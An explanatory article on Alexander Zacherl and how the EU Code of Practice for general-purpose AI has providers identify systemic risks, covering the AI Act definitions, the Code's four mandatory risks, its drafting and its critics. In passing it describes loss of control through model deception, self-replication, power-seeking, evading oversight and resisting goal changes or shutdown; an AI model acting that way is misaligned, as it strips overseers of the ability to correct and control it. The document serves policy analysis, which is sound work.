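# Alexander Zacherl and systemic risk identification in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

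## Who is Alexander Zacherl, and what was the working group asked to do?

Alexander Zacherl is a German game and systems designer who helped write the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document that sets out how the companies behind large AI models can meet their duties under EU law. Zacherl was one of two vice-chairs of Working Group 2, the drafting group on risk identification and assessment, from 30 September 2024.

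A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced of these models, who must identify the "systemic risks" a model poses and then reduce them. The article that imposes this duty contains no list of such risks and no method for finding them, and Working Group 2 was asked to propose both. A good part of the industry has since promised to follow the result. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, and Meta as the notable absence.

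### From online games to AI research

Zacherl started making games in 2009, straight after university. In *My MMO Interview*, which the German gaming site Mein MMO published in 2014, he recalled that he had planned to found a company of some kind and was rather surprised that it turned out to be a game studio. He first co-founded the studio Bit Barons. *Alexander Zacherl*, his entry in the MobyGames database of game credits, lists him as game designer of *San Juan*, a 2012 iPad game, and as an additional designer on *SpellForce III* (2017).

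His larger project was a competitive online game, *Das Tal* ("The Valley"), later renamed *The Exiled*. Zacherl co-founded the Munich studio behind it, Fairytale Distillery, which had four full-time developers, according to Engadget. Bavaria contributed more than 80,000 euros. Players fought over territory and scarce resources, alone or in clans, in worlds that ran for a fixed time and then ended. Zacherl told Mein MMO that the fixed ending was meant to prevent stagnation, because in most such games alliances harden after a while and newcomers have no chance. A cap on how much a character could gain in a day similarly meant that nobody would need to play for twelve hours to keep up. Asked whether the closing battle against an outside enemy had a moral, he said it had a small one, that people are strong only in groups and have to tackle the really big problems together.

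Zacherl worked as an environment designer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Environment designers build the simulated worlds used in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program (an "agent") acts in such a world and learns from the rewards it receives. The design of the world determines what an agent can learn and what an experiment can show. Zacherl lists two papers from this period.

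In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) studied whether an agent could learn by watching an expert and remember what it had learned after the expert left. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, gaining a point for each correct sphere and losing one for each wrong sphere. Every task had two equally good orders, one the reverse of the other, and the expert showed only one, so an agent that kept choosing the expert's order was evidently copying rather than working out a solution alone. The paper credits Zacherl with environment design, environment development and agent analysis. The team also reported a failure that they described as a safety matter. Because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, it would also follow a wrong demonstration and repeat it after the expert left.

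A year later, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to handle unfamiliar tasks within minutes, with no further training. Their simulated world allowed more than 10^40 different tasks. Much of that variety came from small rules such as "when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both vanish and other objects appear". The designers could hide these rules from the agent so that it had to experiment. It adapted about as fast as trained human players. Zacherl has more credits on this paper than on the earlier one, covering design leadership, agent analysis, task authoring, visualisation and human experiments. The largest agent had about 500 million parameters, which the team believed to be a record at the time for a model trained from scratch by reinforcement learning.

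Zacherl says he is intrigued by "emergent social dynamics in complex systems". This fits his work both on games and at DeepMind, but it isn't evidence of how he approached the Code.

After DeepMind, Zacherl moved to the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the British government's body for testing advanced AI. According to his official biography in the Commission's announcement of the drafting team, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), he was there from its inception and helped build two of its teams, one for technical research and one for evaluating autonomous systems. One of the institute's co-founders, Nitarshan Rajkumar, also became a vice-chair for the Code, in a different working group. Zacherl's biography, which describes him as "an independent Systems Designer", is the only one of the thirteen in the announcement that lists no current institution.

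### What the AI Act requires

The duties that concerned Working Group 2 apply only to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". *Article 55* of the AI Act requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, sale or use. They must also track and report serious incidents. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists the remaining duty, which is to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

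Everything then hangs on what a systemic risk is, and for that one has to read several definitions together, all of them on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. "Risk" is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. "High-impact capabilities", in Article 3(64), are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Article 3(65) builds on both. A systemic risk

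- is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models;
- has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole;
- can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

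This definition is very broad about whom a risk may hurt but narrow about where the risk comes from. Harm to fundamental rights or to "society as a whole" could cover nearly anything people worry about with AI. But the risk also has to be specific to capabilities at the frontier, and a harm that much weaker models cause just as easily would seem to fail that condition. Anyone drawing up a list of systemic risks has to decide how much weight to give each part of the definition.

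High-impact capabilities are also defined relative to the most advanced models, so a model that doesn't change can stop meeting the definition as its competitors improve.

The compute threshold does not move in this way. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). Campos gave GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as a rough idea of the scale. The European Commission uses a hundredth of the threshold, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. According to the law firm Steptoe, a model below the 10^25 threshold can also qualify if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

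So the threshold is an easily checked stand-in for capability. It covered a handful of models in 2024, but it will cover many more as training runs grow larger and more common, including models that are nowhere near the frontier. Zacherl and eight fellow drafters warned of this in a joint statement in July 2025, and said they had written their rules for only about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, last updated on 20 July 2026, still gave the same threshold.

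According to the same page, the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the main changes in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* are to other parts of the Act: later dates for "high-risk" systems (a separate category), two new prohibitions, and more enforcement powers for the AI Office.

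### Why the Act needed a Code

Article 55 requires a company's evaluations to reflect the state of the art, but it does not specify which evaluations qualify, which risks to test for, or when a risk is low enough.

In EU product law, technical standards usually supply this sort of detail. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the first draft, describes the AI Act as product-safety legislation that relies heavily on "harmonised standards", which are operational rules from European standards bodies. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. No such standard existed for the most advanced AI models when the Act came into force in August 2024, and the duties would start a year later. Article 56 therefore provides for a code of practice.

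Signing the Code is optional, but not signing means more work. Under the second paragraph of Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. Supervision is more predictable for signatories because the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these companies, focuses on whether they follow the Code. However, the Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

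### The four working groups

The AI Office organised the drafting and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes four working groups, open to companies, civil society, rightsholders, academics and others. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024.

| Group | Remit | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
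|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright-related rules | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2 | Risk identification and assessment, including evaluations | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Internal risk management and governance of providers | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

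Samwald, who chaired Zacherl's group, is an associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna and works on AI for science and medicine. Ziosi was a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she studied standards for frontier AI. Group 2 dealt with finding and measuring risks, Group 3 with reducing them, and Group 4 with who inside a company is responsible for this work. The European Commission said the Code should include a "systemic risk taxonomy", an ordered list of the kinds of systemic risk, and this was Group 2's job.

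The chairs and vice-chairs had limited discretion, and their job was partly editorial. In its call for participants, the European Commission made them "responsible for synthesising submissions" from a public consultation and from the participants. The Commission also promised the AI companies separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, in addition to the general meetings.

The Code's four working groups produced three chapters. Group 1 produced the two on transparency and copyright, which concern every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Groups 2, 3 and 4 together produced the third, the Safety and Security Chapter, which concerns only providers of the most advanced models. Risk identification takes up the second of that chapter's ten commitments and Appendix 1, which contains, among other things, the four risks that every signatory must assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss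 of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation). Samwald, Ziosi and Zacherl have no separate chapter on risk identification under their names, and all nine chairs and vice-chairs of Groups 2, 3 and 4 are responsible for the Safety and Security Chapter as a whole.

### What is on record

Little is on record in Zacherl's name alone, and most of it concerns games. The clearest example about the Code is his *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website he built to make the full text easier to read. In its introductory note, which he signed, he takes the blame for any discrepancy between the site and the official documents. Such writing is evidence of what Zacherl thinks, but only on the subjects he chose to write about.

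All thirteen experts signed the letter that opens Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the AI Office published on 19 December 2024. The July 2025 statement, which appears above the chapter's text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, comes from the nine experts responsible for that chapter. Zacherl's signature on a joint text shows that he was willing to stand behind it, but not that he wrote any given sentence or would have put it the same way alone.

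The Code's text is even weaker evidence about any one person. It doesn't attribute passages to individual drafters, and it went through several rounds of comment from companies, civil society and independent experts. The nine mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints in their statement. So even a line that clearly began in Working Group 2 may be one that nobody in the group would have chosen.

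## How does the Code tell a company to identify systemic risks?

Before a signatory of the Safety and Security Chapter puts a new model on the EU market, it has to decide which systemic risks the model poses. It searches for risks itself, starting from very broad types of harm. It also has to assess four fixed risks, regardless of what it finds.

Both duties come from Measure 2.1 of the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Appendix 1 contains the accompanying lists.

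### The company's own search

The company compiles a list of candidate risks, analyses each one, and then decides which of them are systemic.

Appendix 1.1 gives five types of risk for the list: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These match the harms in the AI Act's definition. The appendix adds about a dozen examples that signatories have to draw on, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security and democratic processes. A company may well drop most of these later, but it has to consider them at this stage.

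The company must also consider three kinds of information. The first is not specific to the model, and includes research literature, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews with experts or members of the public. The second is about the model and similar models, including near misses, where serious harm could have happened but didn't. The third is anything the AI Office or its scientific panel has told the company or published, which lets the AI Office alert every signatory to a new danger without amending the Code.

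Next comes the analysis of each candidate. Appendix 1.2.1 lists three "essential" characteristics of a systemic risk, which are the AI Act's own conditions: specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact on the EU market, and spread at scale across the value chain. A company that was unsure what the first of these means will not find out here. Appendix 1.2.2 is more helpful, with six "contributing" characteristics:

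- Capability-dependent: the risk grows as models become more capable, or may appear only at the frontier.
- Reach-dependent: the risk grows with the model's reach.
- High velocity: the harm can arrive quickly, perhaps before anyone can respond.
- Compounding or cascading: the risk can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- Difficult or impossible to reverse: repairing the damage would take extraordinary effort or time, if anyone could do it at all.
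- Asymmetric impact: a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The appendix doesn't give these six any weights or state how many a risk must have. A risk must meet all three essential conditions to qualify, but a slow and reversible harm that meets them could still qualify.

The company also looks at where a risk comes from. Appendix 1.3 gives a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources, sorted into three groups. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as carrying out cyber-attacks, automating AI research or evading human oversight. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as discriminating, making things up or resisting changes to its goals. The third group is "affordances" and context, roughly the situation in which the model operates, such as its access to tools, how many people use it and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. The distinction is useful because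 the same capability can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. For example, a model that can write attack code is more dangerous if it can also run that code on the open internet.

Under a single line in Measure 2.1, the company identifies the systemic risks "based on" its analysis, and nobody outside has to approve the result. The chapter's recitals, which guide how to read it, limit the company's freedom a little. In the recital on precaution, signatories accept that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends, so the fact that few people use a model in a certain way yet is a poor reason to drop a risk. Another recital calls for a good-faith reading of Appendix 1 in cases of doubt, in light of the probability and severity of harm.

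### The four specified risks

Signatories have none of this discretion over the four risks in Appendix 1.4. They can't skip assessing one of these risks by arguing that it isn't systemic. A signatory can conclude that its model poses very little danger of, say, a radiological attack, but only by assessing that risk.

The definitions are narrower than the names suggest. Samwald and colleagues did not list exclusions, so the right-hand column below is based on the wording of the definitions.

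| Specified risk | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making the weapons or materials much easier to obtain or much more damaging | Conventional weapons, such as guns and ordinary explosives |
| Loss of control | Humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Harm from a model that reliably obeys people with bad aims |
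| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for instance by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities | Small or crude attacks, such as a single forged email |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | False answers that nobody intended, and the manipulation of one ordinary person |

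Three of the four risks concern what a model enables. Loss of control concerns the model's own behaviour, and its definition lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking. The definition doesn't require the model to have hostile aims. A model that people could no longer reliably shut down would meet it even if the model had done no damage yet.

The definition of harmful manipulation has the most conditions. The distortion must be strategic, target many people or a few important ones, and work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Many people would call it manipulation if a chatbot made lonely users dependent on it, but the definition doesn't obviously apply unless there is a strategy behind it. The company would have to identify that risk in its own search, where public mental health is one of the examples. Risks from conventional weapons could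 be identified in the same way, because the list of sources mentions capabilities for acquiring other weapons.

The list of four may change. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

### What happens to a risk after identification

Measure 2.2 requires the company to develop scenarios for each risk on its list, describing how the harm might come about through this particular model. The measure is a single sentence, and it requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate".

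The company later uses the scenarios to model the pathways from the model to the harm. The scenarios also affect how thorough testing must be. Under Appendix 3, which Zacherl's website reproduces, testers must draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the misusers in the scenario could. A scenario about a lone amateur therefore sets a lower minimum than one about a well-funded criminal group, although testers must use state-of-the-art techniques in either case.

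For each identified risk, the company then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and keeps monitoring after release. Some of the tests must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate".

Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it writes and justifies itself. For the four specified risks, Measure 4.1 requires "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of risk that the company defines in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be one that the model has not reached. For any other identified risk, the company may use different criteria if tiers don't suit that risk.

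A company that uses tiers must also use its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out its general approach, to describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Neither duty applies to a risk for which the company uses other criteria, which gives it some reason to find tiers unsuitable.

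A signatory may go ahead with a model only if each identified risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and go back to identifying risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that repeats until all identified risks are at an acceptable level. Because the cycle covers only identified risks, a risk that the company left off its list gets no risk tiers or tests of its own unless later monitoring or an incident leads the company to add it.

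The company reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include the results of relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. For its most capable models, the company must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

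The Model Report must describe how the company searched for risks beyond the specified four, but Measure 7.3 doesn't expressly require a reason for each candidate risk the company dropped. The AI Office can find out more, because signatories must keep track of their key decisions and provide evidence of them on request. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

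Outsiders can't easily tell how much the open search adds in practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary under the Code, lists cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control as key risk categories, which are the same four the Code specifies. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document written by the AI evaluation organisation METR for a hypothetical developer, has the company assess those four and identify any additional systemic risks. The sample shows that METR took the open search seriously, but it isn't evidence that companies do.

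### A constructed example

Suppose a company has trained a model more capable than any on the market. The model can write and run software for days without help, and recruitment firms want to build products on it. The company has three candidate systemic risks to consider: automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, discrimination in hiring at scale, and concentration of power.

Software vulnerabilities are easy to identify as a systemic risk because cyber offence is on the Code's list, and its definition explicitly mentions automated vulnerability discovery. The company could also consider the threat to public security and critical infrastructure and find that all three essential characteristics are present, but it doesn't need to.

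The company's judgement still matters a lot in later steps. A company might set one tier at finding known flaws in small programs, another at finding unknown flaws in widely used software with expert guidance, and a third at doing so with no guidance. It then has to decide whether a model that has reached the second tier is acceptable. The same skill helps defenders repair their systems, and the balance between offence and defence is one of the sources in Appendix 1.3. A company that expects defenders to benefit first could justify a release that a more pessimistic company would refuse.

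Discrimination in hiring is not one of the four specified risks, so whether it is identified as a systemic risk depends on the company's own search. Appendix 1.1 includes non-discrimination among its examples, and the company must at least consider it. The risk seems to meet two of the essential characteristics easily. If thousands of employers use products built on the model, a bias in it could affect the EU market and would spread through the value chain. It is harder to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because much weaker models can also rank job applications unfairly.

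In their joint statement of July 2025, Zacherl and the chapter's eight other drafters asked the European Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. On that reading, the company has a good case for dropping the risk, at least if it expects employers to use the model only to sort applications. The case is weaker if the model can interview candidates, check references and choose whom to hire by itself. Employers might then hand over the whole process, which they would not have done with an older model, and the scale of the harm would depend on the new capabilities.

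If the company keeps the risk on its list, capability tiers may not suit it, since a more capable model isn't necessarily more biased. The company could instead set a maximum gap between the rates at which the model recommends equally qualified applicants from different groups. If the company drops the risk, it doesn't assess the model for that risk under the Code, though other EU laws on discrimination still apply.

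Specificity is the easier condition for concentration of power to meet. A small group that wants to run a large organisation or a state normally needs many other people to cooperate. A model that could do those people's work would remove this check, while weaker models couldn't. The risk would also be hard to reverse, and a few actors could bring it about, so it fits the contributing characteristics better than hiring discrimination does.

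The condition in doubt is whether the risk spreads across the value chain, and the company's wording of the risk could decide the outcome before the analysis begins. If the company writes "many businesses come to depend on one provider", the harm spreads through the value chain. If it writes "the provider keeps its best model for itself and uses it to gain power", nothing needs to pass into anyone else's products, so the risk may not meet the condition. In the second version, the company would also be judging a risk from which it stands to gain.

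The Code's compulsory assessment of loss of control does not fill this gap either. Its definition of that risk is about humans being unable to direct a model, but a few people could concentrate power by using a model that follows their instructions perfectly.

### How the list compares with the academic literature

The Code's compulsory list looks short compared with the range of risks researchers have written about. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) set out to record the large-scale risks discussed in the academic literature. None of the Code's chairs or vice-chairs, including Zacherl, is among the paper's eight authors.

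The team searched three databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents for a closer check, and the team included 86 of these in the review. The team drew up 13 categories and 50 sources of risk from a rapid reading of the 86 documents. They called this a first version and took no position on whether any of the risks was plausible.

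A rough match with the Code looks like this:

| Treatment in the Code | Categories in Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Largely compulsory | Control; warfare (meaning nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons) |
| Partly compulsory | Security; information; democracy |
| Matter for the company's own search | Discrimination; economy; environment; fundamental rights; harms to non-humans; power |
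| Not named as a risk | Governance; irreversible change |

In the partial matches, the overlap is limited. "Security" includes cyber warfare, which the Code covers under cyber offence, but also arms races and geopolitical instability, which the Code doesn't cover. "Democracy" and "information" are compulsory only where they involve harmful manipulation. Uuk and colleagues treat irreversible change as a category of risk, but in the Code it is a characteristic that any risk might have.

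The researchers' list is longer in large part because they searched for large-scale harms from artificial intelligence in general. They quoted the AI Act's definition of systemic risk but did not ask whether each harm was specific to the most advanced models. Under the Code, a signatory must consider six of their 13 categories but may then drop them, and specificity is the condition that several of the six are most likely to fail.

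Uuk and colleagues concluded that systemic harm is usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden event, and rarely has a single source. Two of the Code's contributing characteristics, high velocity and asymmetric impact, fit a sudden catastrophe much better. A company that relies on these two will tend to rank a cyber-attack above a slow loss of trust in institutions, though the Code does not exclude the latter.

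## How was the Code drafted, and what has Zacherl said about it?

The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code in nine months, producing three public drafts before the final version. They were unpaid and worked almost entirely online, and they complained in their covering notes that they had too little time.

### From the first meeting to the final text

The AI Office invited participants at the end of July 2024, just before the AI Act came into force. A public consultation closed on 18 September with 427 submissions, and the opening meeting was held on 30 September. The drafters then published a draft, collected written comments, met companies and other participants, and wrote the next version. They also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

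| Version | Published | Comments due | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 36 pages, with open questions for readers |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 66 pages, with sample performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Four documents, without the indicators |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | Three separate chapters |

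The first draft drew 354 responses and the second 336. The drafters published the second draft three weeks after the deadline for comments on the first, so they would have had to read about 17 responses a day while rewriting the text.

In Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), all thirteen admitted to having "insufficient time" for detailed proposals. A month later, Oliver and colleagues warned that if a passage had not changed, they might not have got to it yet. A rule that survived from one draft to the next is therefore not necessarily one that Zacherl or anyone else had decided to keep.

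The AI Act required a finished Code by 2 May 2025. In February, Euronews reported a delay of at least a month, because the drafters wanted more time to work in feedback from industry. They finished it more than two months late.

### Who decided what

The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs drafted the Code. They could adopt a rule that most participants disliked, and sometimes did, whereas European standards bodies work by consensus.

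The AI Office controlled most of the process around the text. It chose the drafters, wrote the consultation questions, set the timetable, decided who could take part and gave legal advice. It also kept responsibility for the template that companies use to summarise their training data, although the AI Act lists this among the subjects for a code. The finished Code could count towards compliance only once the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had assessed it as adequate. They published their assessments on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply.

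The division of labour between the AI Office and the drafters was not always clear, including on systemic risk, which was Working Group 2's area. The AI Office added a box to the second draft, pointing out that the AI Act already defines systemic risk and that the drafters' considerations on the subject might belong in official guidelines instead. The final chapter still contains these considerations, in Appendix 1, so the drafters kept the task but had to work within a legal definition they couldn't change.

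Twenty-six companies signed. The first signatures and the official assessments came within about three weeks of publication, which suggests that the drafters already knew roughly what the companies and the Commission would accept. It is hard to say who is responsible for the result, because nobody held a formal vote and no single group controlled all of the drafting, signing and approval.

### Complaints about the process

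The companies' access to the drafters caused the most obvious unease. Providers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants mostly met the chairs at four plenary sessions, where only a few people could speak, though anyone could ask for a separate meeting.

The workshops had a legal basis and a practical one. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, model providers are invited to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". Providers are also the only ones who can sign the Code, and they know most about how their models work. Both reasons seem fair to me, but neither removes the worry, because the companies with the most useful knowledge also had the most to gain from weaker rules.

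It is difficult to establish how much difference the access made. The second draft required signatories to publish versions of their safety frameworks and Model Reports. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required this only where publication is necessary for assessing or reducing risk, a change that companies would have welcomed. The drafters said they made it to align the Code more closely with the AI Act. That may well be the whole explanation, but an outsider can't check it against what companies said in the workshops.

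The choice of drafters is also open to criticism. Most worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Canada, which is unusual for an EU rulebook. In the covering notes, the drafters replied that the AI Office had selected them for expertise, experience, independence (including a lack of financial interests), and gender and geographic diversity. The only lawyers among the thirteen worked on copyright, which is a less visible problem. The nine who wrote the Safety and Security Chapter had to apply a difficult legal definition and relied on the AI Office for legal advice.

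Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act also complained, in a letter quoted by Eunews, that it was "undemocratic" to narrow an adopted law through a code. They were objecting to how the list of risks treated fundamental rights, but their objection also applies to the procedure, since nobody had elected the drafters.

### What Zacherl has said alone

All the chairs and vice-chairs signed a confidentiality declaration. They may not disclose details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. This may partly explain why Zacherl has said so little in public about the work, although a ban on describing the process wouldn't obviously prevent him from giving an opinion on the finished text.

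The main statement in Zacherl's name alone is a note on the website that hosts the Code's full text. In it, Zacherl calls the site an "unofficial, best-effort service" for observers and members of the working groups, refers readers to the official documents for the authoritative version, and invites corrections through GitHub or by email. Zacherl credits the site's explainer and two sets of frequently asked questions to "the respective Chairs and Vice Chairs", so they aren't Zacherl's personal views.

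The site was part of the drafting process. When the thirteen published the third draft in March 2025, they encouraged all readers to visit a website with the same contents and purpose. By then the Code was spread over four documents, and participants had 19 days to comment. Zacherl evidently thought people should be able to find their way around the rules, but the note contains no opinion on whether the rules are good.

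Zacherl also lists a 2025 video interview in English with Francesco Salerno, titled "Ad Abstra".

### The joint statement on who should be covered

The Safety and Security Chapter's nine drafters said much more in their joint statement of 10 July 2025, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They called their own chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". Most of the statement is about what the Commission still had to do, and its longest argument is about the number of companies covered.

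The nine had assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and they said they had repeatedly told the AI Office so. The drafts support this. In December 2024, all thirteen drafters wrote that if the number turned out not to be small, they might have to change the Code significantly, for example by adding tiers of commitments that focused on the most dangerous models. In March 2025, they thought information from the AI Office seemed to confirm their assumption. By July, the nine were worried about estimates that hundreds of models would pass the compute threshold within a few years.

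They argue that the legal definition ties systemic risk to the frontier, where only a few companies operate at any one time, while more and more models behind it cross the fixed threshold. The wording of the AI Act supports much of this. Because the threshold creates only a presumption, the provider of a model that is plainly behind the frontier has a good argument that the presumption is wrong.

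The figure of 5 to 15 companies is the drafters' estimate of how the law would work in practice, and they were right to call it an assumption. The definition does not specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or how far behind the leader a model can be and still match it. A regulator could therefore count three companies or thirty without contradicting the text.

Their reading also faces a safety objection. A model at the frontier in 2025 might be able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. By 2027, a dozen better models could exist, all with strong safeguards, and a new company could release a model at the 2025 level with none. On a strict reading, the danger would no longer be specific to frontier capabilities, so it wouldn't be a systemic risk. But an attacker would choose this model over the better ones because it has no safeguards.

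The drafters' best reply is that they wrote the chapter for companies with the resources to follow it. Under Appendix 3, for example, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for most model evaluations, and signatories normally have to use independent evaluators too. Hundreds of companies could not all do this, and the AI Office could hardly read all their reports. The tiers that the drafters mentioned in December 2024 might have dealt with both problems by keeping weaker models in scope with lighter duties.

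In July the nine proposed four other remedies:

- raising or otherwise updating the compute threshold;
- giving providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption;
- exploring thresholds based on something other than computing power, such as capabilities;
- announcing enforcement priorities that limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

A higher threshold would be the simplest remedy, but it would go out of date in the same way. Capability thresholds would be closer to the definition, but people would have to agree on the tests. The fourth remedy goes further than the others, because even a company at the frontier could use it to drop a risk, as in the example of discrimination in hiring.

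The Code requires less of a signatory for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the chapter's publication. Campos gave the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and protects the other two in a similar way, most of the effort goes into Opus.

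This does little for the latecomers the nine were worried about, though. Under Appendix 2, a signatory needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its architecture and safeguards. A company has that for its own models but rarely for a competitor's, so the clause mostly helps companies that already have a frontier model.

The European Commission seems to share the drafters' view of who is covered. On its page for the Code, it describes the chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers of the most advanced models". But it was still using the same threshold a year after the statement.

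### What became of the other recommendations

The whistleblower channel is the clearest success. The nine wanted one because they considered existing legal protection too limited. They asked for anonymous reporting and the same rights that whistleblowers have when they report to national authorities. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a channel at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it in any official EU language and can stay anonymous. Legal protection against retaliation did not begin until 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025), so for about eight months people could report a breach of the AI Act without the protection that the nine had wanted to strengthen.

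The nine asked for a review of the Code about every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes. The Commission has committed to reviews at least that often. The nine also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance between reviews, because best practice changes faster than that. One example so far is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how companies should divide responsibility for risk, with a detailed checklist. It concerns Commitment 8, not risk identification.

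The third type of update is for emergencies. In the third draft, the drafters intended it for an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm, and admitted that they hadn't worked out the details. In July the nine added that such updates should be very rare and could take effect immediately. It is unclear how this would work with a voluntary code. The preamble to the third draft still required signatories to sign any update, so a company that disliked an emergency rule could presumably refuse.

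The Commission is further from what the nine wanted on staffing than on anything else. They endorsed other experts' call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the AI Act. They also wanted faster hiring and better pay, and cited as the model the UK's AI Security Institute, with its in-house headhunters and recruiting trips to California. Zacherl and Rajkumar had both worked there, but the statement doesn't attribute the passage to anyone.

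According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the safety unit has just over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 people across the safety and compliance units, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people, a little over half of the 200. Other experts also consider the numbers too low. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

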